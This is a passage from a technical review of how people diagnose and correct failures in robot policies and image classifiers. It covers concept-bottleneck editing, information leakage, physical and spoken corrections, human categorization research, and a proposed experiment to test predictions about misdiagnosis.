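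In 119 attempts, the arms were out of step and the push was too weak. In replays of these attempts, correcting the timing alone opened the door only three times, lowering the required force alone never opened it, and making both changes opened it every time.

When the arm with the key was late, no one could tell from a recording whether the push had also been too weak. The other arm pushed equally hard in every such attempt on a given door, and whether that was enough depended only on the invisible threshold. Bonin and colleagues calculated that the best possible AUROC here is exactly 0.5, or chance.

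A robot can still recover without knowing the cause. Bonin and colleagues compared strategies on 386 blocked attempts, with two tries for each. Naming a single cause and correcting it repaired 211 attempts. Another strategy checked only whether the arms had acted at the same time and made the matching correction. If that failed, it made both corrections. It repaired 297 attempts, as many as when the robot knew the true cause. This worked because there were only two possible corrections, and both were already known.

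The researchers also tested whether the vision-language model Qwen3-VL 8B could tell which arm had been late. A probe on its internal activations identified the late arm with an AUROC of about 0.98, but the model's answers depended on the wording of the question. For the arm with the key, three wordings gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.98, so a wrong answer didn't mean the model had missed the delay. The same could be true of people who choose the wrong concept after watching a robot fail, but none of the human studies above compared different wordings.

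## What happens when a correction is expressed in the wrong concepts?

Even a correct diagnosis doesn't change a policy by itself. Someone has to pass it on in a form the robot can use, such as an edited list of concepts, new training data, a push on the arm or a sentence. The five main routes fail in different ways when the driver isn't among the concepts they can carry:

| Route | What the person supplies | What can happen if the driver isn't on the list |
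|---|---|---|
| Removing a concept from a bottleneck | The name of a concept to delete | Other concepts or an unnamed channel still carry the driver |
| Overwriting a concept's value | The right value in one scene | The decision still depends on the driver and may get worse |
| Varying a concept in the training data | The name of something that shouldn't matter | The driver predicts the right action as well as before |
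| Adjusting a reward built from listed features | A push or a demonstration | The robot attributes the correction to a listed feature |
| Speaking or writing | A sentence | The system turns the sentence into a change that misses the driver |

### How much of a correction can people name?

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the change a policy needs is a step in a space with three axes, and people have names for only the first two. The needed change is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has a squared length of 0.36 + 0 + 0.64 = 1. A person can supply any correction of the form (*a*, *b*, 0), which leaves a squared error of

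(0.6 − *a*)² + (0 − *b*)² + 0.8²

This is smallest when *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0. The last term doesn't depend on *a* or *b*, so the best nameable correction removes 36% of the squared error and leaves 64%.

Making the correction stronger in the same words increases the error. If the policy still fails and the person doubles the correction to (1.2, 0, 0), the squared error returns to 1, its value before any correction.

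In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) used this geometry to build image classifiers. For each concept, they found a direction in a network's activations that separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. A simple classifier then made its decision using only the part of the activations that lies along these directions.

How much this loses depends on the task. Eight concepts that dermatologists use, such as "blue-whitish veil", were nearly enough for a classifier of skin lesions, which scored an AUROC of 0.947 with them, compared with 0.963 for the original network. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday images, accuracy fell from 70% to 52% even with 170 concepts. These numbers measure how well the named concepts support a decision. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the change a robot policy needs lies along directions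 that people can name.

### Removing a concept and retraining

Deleting the opponent's paddle repaired the Pong agent because the paddle was on the agent's list of concepts. Ordinary users can make such repairs too. In a study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 30 people removed an average of 3.65 concepts from a classifier in about 34 seconds. Their edits improved the classifier about half as much as fine-tuning did, without any new data.

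Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, point out two ways that removing a concept can fail. The remaining concepts may partly encode the removed one, so it still influences the model. Or the model may have relied on the removed concept so heavily that it performs badly without it.

Their remedy uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. Suppose a model recognises waterbirds by the water behind them, and someone marks "water" as irrelevant. The method scores every training picture for water, then trains a second classifier to tell the real pairs of score and label from pairs with shuffled labels. If η is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set, the picture gets the weight

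*u* = η / (1 − η)

For example, suppose a dataset has 100 waterbirds, 90 over water and 10 over land, and 100 land birds with the proportions reversed. Shuffling the labels would put about 50 birds in each of the four combinations of bird and background. An ideal classifier then gives each waterbird over water a weight of 50/90, or 0.56, and each waterbird over land a weight of 50/10, or 5. All four combinations count equally after weighting, so the background no longer predicts the bird. The method also alters some pictures from the common combinations, for example by mixing in an image of bamboo. Enouen and Galhotra report that accuracy on the worst-performing combination rose by up to 26%.

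Reweighting depends on somebody marking the right concept. If the feature driving the policy isn't on the list of concepts, no picture gets a score for it, and the weights leave its correlation with the label intact. Reweighting also can't supply a combination that never occurs in the data. The mug robot's data contain no red mug on the right, so there is no such example to give more weight.

The counterfactual method of Peng and colleagues also depends on names, because it varies only the concepts that the user rejects. New demonstrations can vary more than that. An owner who blames the lighting might record the task at different times of day, with the mugs wherever the family left them. Those recordings would break the link between "red" and "left" even though the owner never thought of it. Of the five routes, training data is the most likely to fix an unnamed driver by accident, so it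 is worth varying more than the suspected cause.

### Overwriting a value

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) tested corrections on small wheeled robots playing tag. Two robots, whose policy had a concept bottleneck, defended a goal from two attackers.

One version of the policy used five concepts: whether an opponent was in range, which opponent to chase, the attackers' strategy, and the opponents' relative positions and orientations. Another version used only the first three and had a residual, an extra channel for unnamed information. Both versions trained in simulation, but many of their estimates were wrong on the real robots. A program then overwrote the wrong values at every step.

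| Policy | Concepts corrected | Games won on the real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Five concepts | none | 25% |
| Five concepts | range, target, strategy | 20% |
| Five concepts | position, orientation | 80% |
| Five concepts | all five | 95% |
| Three concepts and a residual | none | 10% |
| Three concepts and a residual | all three | 0% |

With about 20 games per row, the differences between 25% and 20% and between 10% and 0% could easily be chance, but the rise to 80% is much too large for that. Correcting the concepts that a spectator would probably mention, such as who is chasing whom, did not help on its own. Most of the possible improvement came from correcting position and orientation, and people tend to leave position out of their descriptions.

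In this game, the five human concepts on the list were enough to repair the policy. But the corrections came from a program with a motion-capture system, and no person could supply exact positions at every step.

In simulation, a policy with only the three concepts won 23% of games, and adding a residual raised this to 51%. The residual made up for some of the missing concepts, but nobody could correct it.

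### Leakage and residual channels

Designers add residuals on purpose, but unnamed information can also reach a decision through the listed concepts themselves without anyone intending it, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the mug robot's bottleneck has an entry for "the red mug is in view", and the network sets it to 0.91 when that mug is on the left and 0.89 when it is on the right. A person reads both values as "yes", but the part that chooses the action can still use the difference to act on which side the mug is on.

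An entry *Ĉ*, the network's version of a true concept *C*, leaks information about the task when it contains more information about the right answer *Y* than *C* does. Formally, I(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > I(*C*; *Y*), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone.

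Preventing leakage can make a model much less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* compares two models that identify 200 bird species with a list of only 22 concepts. The model that could also use information outside the list was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the model restricted to the list.

Information outside the listed concepts can make an accurate correction harmful. Suppose a robot's estimate of a mug's height is always 2 cm too high, and its residual has learned to compensate by lowering the arm 2 cm, so the arm grasps the mug successfully. If someone then corrects the height estimate, the residual still lowers the arm by 2 cm, and the gripper hits the table.

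In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often true corrections do harm. They corrected a model's concepts one at a time, in many different orders, and counted an order as harmful if the average error ever rose above its level before the first correction. In an artificial task with five listed concepts and several unlisted ones, 84% of orders were harmful for models with no special training. Harm became more common as the unlisted concepts mattered more to the task.

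*In Defense of Information Leakage* argues that models with leakage remain correctable if training also rewards them for getting the answer right when all the listed concepts have their true values. Verghese and colleagues tested this training on bird pictures, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts, and found that it protects only someone who corrects every concept. Correcting all 50 reduced the error on average, but 91.2% of the orders of correction passed through a state that was worse than no correction. Adding a penalty for such states reduced this to 51.4%.

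The harm was smaller than those percentages suggest. At the worst point, the average loss rose by only 0.0054 without the additional penalty and by 0.0004 with it. A person correcting a few concepts would rarely ruin one of these classifiers, but can't assume that every true correction helps. In a robot policy, a small error could matter more because it changes what the robot sees next, though these experiments didn't test that.

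One proposed fix, from *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026), is to adjust the residual whenever somebody corrects a concept. The model learns how the listed concepts and the residual vary together, and uses this to make the adjustment. The paper reports that the model is more accurate than competing models and that corrections still work. But the adjustment follows correlations in the training data. If red mugs always stood on the left in that data, correcting a colour to "red" could also push the residual towards the shortcut, "left".

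### A push that means something else

Some robots plan their movements to minimise a cost, which is the negative of a reward. The cost is a weighted sum of listed features such as height above the table, and people adjust the weights by pushing the arm while it moves. If Φ is the total of each feature along a path, the usual update is

new weights = old weights − α [Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)]

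where α sets the size of the step. If a push lowers the total for height from 10 to 8 and α is 0.1, the weight on height rises by 0.2. Height now costs more, so the robot stays lower from then on.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes what happens when a person corrects a robot for a reason that its features don't capture. A woman pushes the robot's arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot infers that she wants it to carry things lower. Tracking uncertainty about the feature weights doesn't prevent this mistake, because the robot still assumes that its list of features is adequate.

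Their remedy assumes that people don't waste effort. For each push *u*, the robot calculates the smallest push *u*\* that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. Its confidence in the push is

β = *k* / [2(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)]

where *k* is the number of dimensions in which the robot can act. The numbers from the earlier illustration fit here too. Let the woman's push be (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the first axis points down and the third points away from her. The list registers only the first two axes, so *u*\* is (0.6, 0, 0) and the difference in squared effort is 0.64. With *k* = 3, β is about 2.3. If she had pushed almost straight down, leaving a difference of only 0.01, β would have been 150. Confidence is low exactly when much of the push has no name on the list, and the robot then changes its weights very little.

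Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm carrying a cup. When the robot's list of features lacked the one people were correcting, the cautious robot's path was significantly closer to the ideal than the path of a robot that learned from every push (*p* = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the two did equally well. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it as significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted.

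This is expected, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person meant. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a follow-up, notes the same limitation in its own method. Low confidence is also ambiguous, since a clumsy push towards the table looks the same as a push meant to correct something outside the robot's list of features.

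A correction may match none of the robot's features even when its list includes the right one. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learned to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop but only saw the laptop in one place. When the laptop moves, the learned feature still refers to the old position. If someone then pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position, no feature explains the push.

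Adding a new feature each time this happens would make the list grow without limit and make spurious correlations more likely. Lourenço and colleagues instead shift the planned and pushed paths back by the distance the object moved, and check whether an existing feature would have explained the push there. In a simulation with a laptop and a vase, only the laptop feature explained the push, so the program moved that feature to the new position. The demonstration is small and assumes that the robot can tell which objects have moved, but it distinguishes a missing concept from a familiar one tied to a fixed location, which look the same to the person pushing.

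### What can a sentence fix?

People can say anything in a spoken correction, rather than choosing from a fixed list, but the system still has to convert the sentence into a change it can make. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) studied which failures of a finished VLA a person could repair this way. They ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 simulated tasks outside the training set, and one person sorted the failures by instruction.

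| Type of failure | Share of failing instructions: OpenVLA-OFT / π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | 47% / 50% | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row |
| Wrong object | 25% / 22% | Takes a can when asked for the milk |
| Misjudged movement | 23% / 22% | Reaches the right object but doesn't go down far enough |
| Incomplete plan | 5% / 7% | Finishes the first step and abandons the second |

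The first row shows a clear mismatch between human and machine categories. The person uses "the middle bowl" to mean the bowl in the middle of the table, but the policy matches the phrase to the bowl in the middle of the camera image. Repeating the phrase can't fix the mismatch, because these are different bowls.

Kwon and colleagues corrected only the misjudged movements. A person watches a failed run and writes a correction such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts it into a direction, one of three sizes and a time window, and the robot adds a small push to the policy's actions during that window. The policy then finishes the task by itself. In simulation, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones.

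The results on a real arm were more striking. After the researchers moved the robot's base, π0.5 picked up and placed an object in 10 of 30 attempts in each of two conditions. With corrections that took 40 to 80 seconds to write, it succeeded in all 30 attempts in both conditions. With a new object, corrections raised successes from 2 to 24 out of 30. The robot still never succeeded at folding a shirt or stacking boxes, as expected from the classification, because those failures involved the plan.

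Everyday words were enough to correct the pick-and-place tasks, but the correction didn't change what drove the policy. Moving the robot's base made the arm miss by about the same amount every time, so an added push cancelled the miss without anyone needing to know why the move caused it. If someone moves the base again, the old correction may be wrong and the robot will need a new one. A correction can also do harm when the error isn't constant. On a microwave task, applying the correction to all 50 runs fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successful runs fail.

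Kwon and colleagues attribute the value of the sentence to the person's judgment of how large the miss was and when it happened. When they gave GPT-5 mini the same videos and asked for corrections in the same format, the model recovered none of the failures in up to ten attempts. It could use the same vocabulary, which suggests that it lacked something else.

The comparison is fairly weak evidence about people in general. The researchers wrote the human corrections themselves and had chosen what "slightly" and "much" meant for the robot, so an ordinary owner might do worse. GPT-5 mini is also a small model and had only a simple prompt. Kwon and colleagues cite a test in which the stronger GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and misjudged lift heights and timing even when it seemed to understand the task, but that test didn't involve writing corrections. The researchers also didn't compare corrections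 with simply retrying a failed run, which might succeed by luck.

### Can the robot ask about the right feature?

A robot can name a feature and ask about it instead of waiting for a person to name the problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method for finding features that demonstrations have taught badly. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The cup stays upright in every demonstration, but its distance from a laptop varies a lot. Either the person doesn't care about the laptop or they were too focused on the cup to think about it.

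The method compares each feature's variance with the variance expected if the demonstrator was paying attention to that feature, and with the variance expected if they weren't. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives more weight to the feature it named, because the person was presumably concentrating on it.

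In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave demonstrations under three conditions. The study measured how much the quality of the movements the robot would choose changed afterwards, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available movements.

| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Change in quality |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would currently do the task | −0.016 |
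| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant but small, and it depended on the extra weight. Without that weight, the demonstrations that followed a named feature lowered quality by 0.017, much as the other demonstrations did. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So the question may have helped mainly by guiding how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, and less by improving them.

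In the second condition, people watched the robot's own attempt and often misidentified the feature it had learned badly, even though they had just heard a list of the four things that mattered. This agrees with the earlier studies of diagnosis, although here the right answer was always on the list.

Naming the feature didn't guarantee that people understood it the same way. When the robot said it was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", people taught it opposite lessons. Some moved the arm closer than before to show it how to work at a safe distance, while others kept the arm as far away as they could.

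The researchers also made the robot's question easier than it would be in a home by ensuring that it always named the right feature. Outside the study, the robot can ask only about features on the method's candidate list. The method also looks for features that vary too much, but a shortcut can come from a feature that hardly varies. If the red mug is on the left half of the table in every demonstration, the method would treat that consistency as a sign of careful teaching, and the robot wouldn't ask about it.

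## Where does categorization research predict that correction will miss?

Every way of correcting a policy depends on someone's idea of what went wrong, and people form that idea using categories they learned long before they encountered the robot. If research on those categories carries over to robots, it should be possible to predict which mistakes people will make when they correct a policy. The experiments on naming did not involve policies, so these predictions still need testing.

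### Why would good categories mislead?

Everyday categories are good at predicting properties people care about. If you know that something is a mug, you can guess that it is hollow, has a handle and will hold hot coffee. But people learned the category without seeing a robot's errors, so it will predict those errors only if the policy responds to whether an object is a mug, or if mugs happen to appear in situations the policy handles badly.

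Here is an illustration of the second case, with invented numbers. A robot fails on everything at the left of the table. Its owner watches it in eight scenes with one object each, four with a mug and four with a bowl. Four of the eight objects are on the left, so half the runs fail, and the uncertainty about whether a run fails is one bit. The information that a factor *X* carries about failure *F* is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces this uncertainty:

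I(*X*; *F*) = H(*F*) − H(*F* | *X*)

| Objects on the left | Mugs that fail | Bowls that fail | Information from kind | Information from side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mugs, 2 bowls | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 mugs, 1 bowl | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 mugs | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second row, knowing the kind of object leaves a 75:25 split between outcomes, or 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so kind accounts for the remaining 0.19 bits. Side still predicts every failure. But an owner who thinks in kinds of object sees three of four mugs fail and three of four bowls succeed, so "it fails on mugs" looks right. The owner can easily dismiss the mug that worked and the bowl that didn't as luck.

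Uneven splits like this are common. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight objects go on the left, and only 36 of them put two mugs and two bowls there. If the owner places the objects at random, an object's kind will therefore carry some information about failure almost half the time.

Category utility, the measure based on a guessing game, helps explain why the owner thinks in kinds. Suppose mugs and bowls are equally common and each have three features of their own. "Mug" then has a utility of 0.75, while "on the left" has a utility of zero, because knowing that an object is on the left doesn't help you guess its features. If we add "the robot fails on it" to the list of features, the utility of "on the left" rises to 0.375, half that of "mug". A person who deals with mugs and bowls all day therefore has good reason to prefer "mug", even though it is useless for the repair.

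### Six predictions

| Prediction | Related finding about categories | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| People blame a whole object when the driver is a part, a texture or a position | People name objects by kind and seldom mention position | Untested |
| People name something coarser than the driver | Most names are at the basic level | Partly supported |
| People leave out what is constant or expected | People don't mention that a banana is yellow | Partly supported |
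| People blame the unusual item | People do mention that a pepper is blue | Untested |
| Experts find finer causes in their specialty but miss causes foreign to it | Bird experts name species; fingerprint analysts overlook pressure | Untested |
| Two people name different causes for the same failure | People seldom choose the same word for an operation | Supported for image models |

Each prediction is graded on how well it describes people diagnosing a model's errors. Several would get better grades as descriptions of how people talk about pictures.

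Some of the most relevant evidence counts against the first prediction. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 26 non-experts to describe the errors of two image classifiers in *Clarify*. One classified birds as waterbirds or land birds, relying partly on the background. Participants saw pictures from one class at a time, with correctly classified pictures on one side and misclassified ones on the other. They completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." A program then scored how well their phrase separated the errors from the rest, and they could try again.

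The study lists every phrase, and of the 25 bird phrases that were a participant's best by this score, 18 named the background ("forest", "water") and only five named birds. So people don't always blame the object, even without training.

The interface made this easier, though, because every picture on the page showed the same class of bird, so "it fails on waterbirds" could not explain the difference between the two sides. A robot's owner has no such side-by-side comparison and may have only one failed run. There is also an everyday word for a forest, but not for the left half of a table. The prediction remains untested for parts, textures and positions.

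Some participants noticed that the second classifier, which identified blond hair, often failed on "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" people. This was a new finding, and both categories are narrower than the one the classifier was meant to recognise. People seem to use more specific terms than usual when the usual word fits everything in front of them, much as they say "red mug" when there are two mugs.

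The study of error groups by Johnson and colleagues provides evidence of coarse naming. When a description such as "broccoli on pizza" fits a whole group of errors but the model recognises most other pictures that match it, the true cause is something narrower. If the very specific features that Swann and colleagues found in robot policies drive the robots' actions, almost any everyday name will be too coarse.

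The best evidence on omissions comes from only one scenario in one game, the coffee-making agent in the study by Singh and colleagues. Almost nobody blamed the absence of an object the recipe didn't need unless they saw the extra images.

People can miss a factor without reasoning badly if it never varies in the examples they see. Suppose the owner of the robot that fails when the object is on the left saves only the videos of failures. The object is on the left in all of them, so the owner has no reason to single out its position from everything else that stays the same, such as the table and the lighting. The side stands out only when the owner can also see successful runs. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study could see both successes and failures, which probably helped them as much as anything else in the interface.

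There are hints that people blame unusual things. Their phrases for the bird pictures included "motion blur" and "been generated by ai", and for the faces they tried "hats" and "sunglasses", though neither of those was anyone's best phrase by the error score. But we can't tell whether people chose these things because they were unusual without knowing how often they appeared in the pictures. A proper test would add something odd but harmless to the scene and count how many people blame it.

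The expertise prediction has hardly any evidence at all. Lee and colleagues retrained the classifiers using each person's descriptions, and compared the results for non-experts with those for one of the paper's authors. The measure was accuracy on the worst-performing combination, such as waterbirds on land:

| Descriptions used for retraining | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 63.4% | 31.1% |
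| Non-experts, average of each person's best attempt | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Best non-expert | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| An author | 75.7% | 89.1% |

The author did better than the average non-expert on both, but one non-expert did better still on the birds. We can infer little about specialists from this, because the author's expertise was in classifiers, not in birds or hair. The table also somewhat overstates the non-experts' performance by counting only their best attempts. The repair lowered average accuracy on the birds from 96.0% with standard training to 84.1% with the non-experts' descriptions.

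The prediction that correctors will disagree has the clearest support. Three students saw each of Johnson and colleagues' error groups. All three agreed on 25% of the groups, only two agreed on 45%, and all three differed on 30%. Two of a group's three students, picked at random, would therefore agree about it 40% of the time (0.25 + 0.45/3). The students had similar training, so members of a household might agree even less.

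Two different descriptions can both be right, since a group may contain two kinds of error. The students were also describing where the model failed, not why. But disagreement matters in practice because it can lead people to choose different remedies. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) surveyed how people would debug a model's error and found that their proposed actions depended heavily on their hypothesis about its cause. Someone who suspects mislabelled data might inspect the labelling process, which would not fix a shortcut. If one member of a family blames the mugs and another blames the evening light, their robot will get two sets of corrections, and possibly neither will vary the side.

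### Would any good learner find the same categories?

There are good reasons to think these predictions exaggerate the problem. Many policies start from models trained on human captions and labels, so they may inherit human categories. Sawyer and colleagues give this explanation for the basic-level words in their two models' descriptions. Policies may also reach similar categories without inheriting them, because features tend to occur together in the real world. Things with handles and hollow insides also tend to hold drinks, so a learner that uses these correlations should arrive at something like "mug" even if nobody teaches it the word. The experiments with invented objects, where the distribution of features was enough to create a basic level, fit this argument well.

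Several studies of neural networks do too. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks with varied designs and training goals, and found dimensions that recur across networks, some of which encode high-level meaning as well as simple properties of the image. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision repeatedly choose the odd one out of three objects. Sixty-six dimensions, such as "animal-related", could summarise the models' choices, and they aligned strongly with the dimensions behind people's choices.

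The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one learns from images and another from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it.

Wide networks look similar by chance. With some common measures, the similarity between two unrelated representations grows with *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of coordinates and *n* the number of examples. Depth also raises the reported similarity, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. There are 144 pairs of layers to compare in two 12-layer networks and 2,304 in two 48-layer networks.

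Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the examples for one network, so that the pairs no longer corresponded, and repeating the whole comparison, including the choice of the best match. They counted only similarity above what shuffled data can produce. After this correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but the networks still agreed about neighbours, meaning which examples are closest to which. Chance affects neighbour measures much less, since two unrelated representations of *n* examples share an expected *k*/(*n* − 1) of their *k* nearest neighbours, or 1% with ten neighbours and 1,001 examples.

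*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove the agreement in overall structure, so global convergence remains an open question.

Agreement about neighbours still supports the shared-categories argument fairly well. If a mug's nearest neighbours are other mugs in every network, then the word "mug" has something to refer to. But networks and people may still disagree about which *groups* belong together, such as mugs with plates.

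Some evidence also suggests that human categories aren't simply what an efficient learner would find. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared them with the categories of language models, using a measure of how well categories balance compression against lost detail. The models' categories had roughly the same boundaries as people's but missed finer distinctions, such as which members of a category are typical. They were also more efficient than people's by this measure. Human categories serve purposes besides efficient compression, so a policy trained only to act well may not learn them.

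### What do similarity judgements show?

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used the same odd-one-out task to test agreement between people and networks at several levels of abstraction. People saw three pictures and chose the one that didn't belong. For a network, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar representations and counted the third as its choice. Guessing would match the human answer a third of the time.

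| Comparison | Original models | After training on human-like judgements | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the boundary between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |
| Subtle differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |

(The retrained models could exceed the agreement between people because the target was the majority answer, which individuals often miss.)

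The original models did best at category boundaries, which correction by kind of object depends on. SigLIP, whose image encoder π0.5 uses, scored 82% there. The models did much worse with broad categories, where one classifier was barely above chance. It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of texture, colour or background. Telling such a model to treat all animals alike would rely on a category it didn't have.

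The results suggest that human labels or captions are not enough to pass on the whole human hierarchy, but that the hierarchy is useful. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a "teacher" model to human judgements, then used its judgements of ten million sets of three pictures to retrain the other models. The retrained models were better at learning a class from a single example in 32 of 40 tests. They also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, a kind of change that exposes shortcuts. The benefit may depend on the task, since Colin and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment with human judgements helped models retrieve images but could make them worse at classifying them.

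Two systems can also make the same choice for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, using 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects and 20 million choices by VGG-16, an older image classifier. They looked for a small set of dimensions that could predict each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network.

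People and the network agreed moderately on how similar objects were, with a correlation of 0.55, but people relied mostly on meaning, such as whether something is food, while the network relied more on appearance, such as whether it is round or green. Even dimensions that seemed to match differed on inspection. The network's "animal" dimension also gave high values to cages and mesh, presumably because they often appear in pictures of animals.

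Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability of each choice. In a sizable share of cases, the person and the network had chosen the same odd one out, but different dimensions had mattered most. This is the same problem as the mug robot's, in a task that involves no movement. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had a smaller bias towards appearance, so training on language seems to make networks more like people, though differences remain.

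### From similarity to action

All of this evidence concerns which things people and models treat as similar, and none of these models controlled a robot. The removal test comes closest to testing causes, but it identifies what matters for choosing an odd one out, and it works on a statistical summary of the choices rather than on the network itself.

Representational similarity analysis, the usual measure of alignment, is limited because it doesn't take into account what a system goes on to do with its representations. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) used it to compare networks with human judgements and with brain recordings. For each system, the researchers calculate how different the responses to every pair of pictures are, then check whether the two systems rank the pairs in the same order.

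How strongly a network represents a feature can be a very poor guide to how much the network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, point out that networks may represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, which biases comparisons of representations towards the simple ones. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data, where the patterns inside the system look nothing like the computation it performs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) speculates that the most interesting signals in the brain may be in the small share of variation that such comparisons neglect.

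*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analysed a mathematical version of this problem in simple linear networks, where many different internal structures can compute exactly the same function. In some families of solutions, the similarity score between two networks fluctuated unpredictably even when their function was identical. The score reliably indicated shared function only when other constraints forced each function to have a unique internal structure.

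The most relevant warning for robots is in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), which notes that models can differ in how much they use features that occur together in the test data. Two mug robots, one that follows colour and one that follows side, could therefore get a high similarity score on the original training scenes.

The shared-categories argument is probably right that many policies have some internal counterpart to "mug". That helps with corrections that act on the counterpart, such as amplifying it. But the six predictions are about which feature people will blame, and a policy can represent every category its owner uses and still fail because of which side of the table an object is on.

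### An experiment that would test the predictions

Peng and colleagues planted known causes of failure, but they explained the list of concepts before anyone gave a diagnosis, so their main study can't show what people would have said unprompted. Lee and colleagues asked an open question, but about classifiers. A better test would combine the two:

1. **Plant a driver.** Train several policies for a simulated arm, each of which should fail because of one known feature. Check this by changing that feature alone, then each of the others alone, and discard any policy that responds to the wrong one.
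2. **Control what the scenes reveal.** Show each person 16 runs, half of them failures, with eight mugs and eight bowls. For some people, split the kinds evenly across the planted driver. For others, put six of the eight mugs among the failures, so that kind carries 0.19 bits as in the illustration.
3. **Add an oddity.** Put a rubber duck in half of the successes and half of the failures, where it carries no information.
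4. **Ask an open question.** People write down why they think the robot fails before they see any list of concepts.
5. **Ask for predictions.** People say whether the robot will succeed in new scenes that separate the driver from the kind of object. Some may predict correctly without being able to say why.
6. **Show the list.** People answer again with a list of concepts, while a control group answers again without one.

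One of the policies should actually fail on mugs. Without that comparison, a low score for position might only mean that the task was hard.

| Planted driver | Predicted answer | Result that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Handle points away from the gripper | "Mugs" | People name the handle as often as they name mugs when mugs are the driver |
| Object is in the left half of the table | "Mugs", when most of those on the left are mugs | People name the side equally often in the even and uneven conditions |
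| A cloth that was on the table in all of training is missing | Anything but the cloth | People name the cloth as often as an added object that causes failure |
| Blade is serrated | "Knives" from carpenters, "bread knives" from cooks | Cooks are no more specific than carpenters |
| Camera has moved | Something about the task, from both groups | Either group names the camera as often as a cause from its own trade |

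An experiment could use one set of policies for kitchenware and another for tools, and test cooks and carpenters on both. Each group would act as novices in the other's domain, as the dog and bird experts did. The experiment would need about 58 people in each group it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 25% in the share of people who name the feature that drives the policy.

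Free answers need careful scoring. Lee and colleagues used CLIP to match phrases to pictures, and Colin and colleagues used it to score how well people's descriptions fit a feature's images. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP can misjudge a good description because of its wording, and it may do especially badly with "on the left" if captions seldom mention position. In a simulator, a program can instead look up which scenes a description fits and calculate how many bits the description carries about failure. Two raters who don't know the planted driver could then sort the answers by type and decide which ones mean the same thing, as Johnson and colleagues' raters did. Their ratings would also show how often two people blame different causes.

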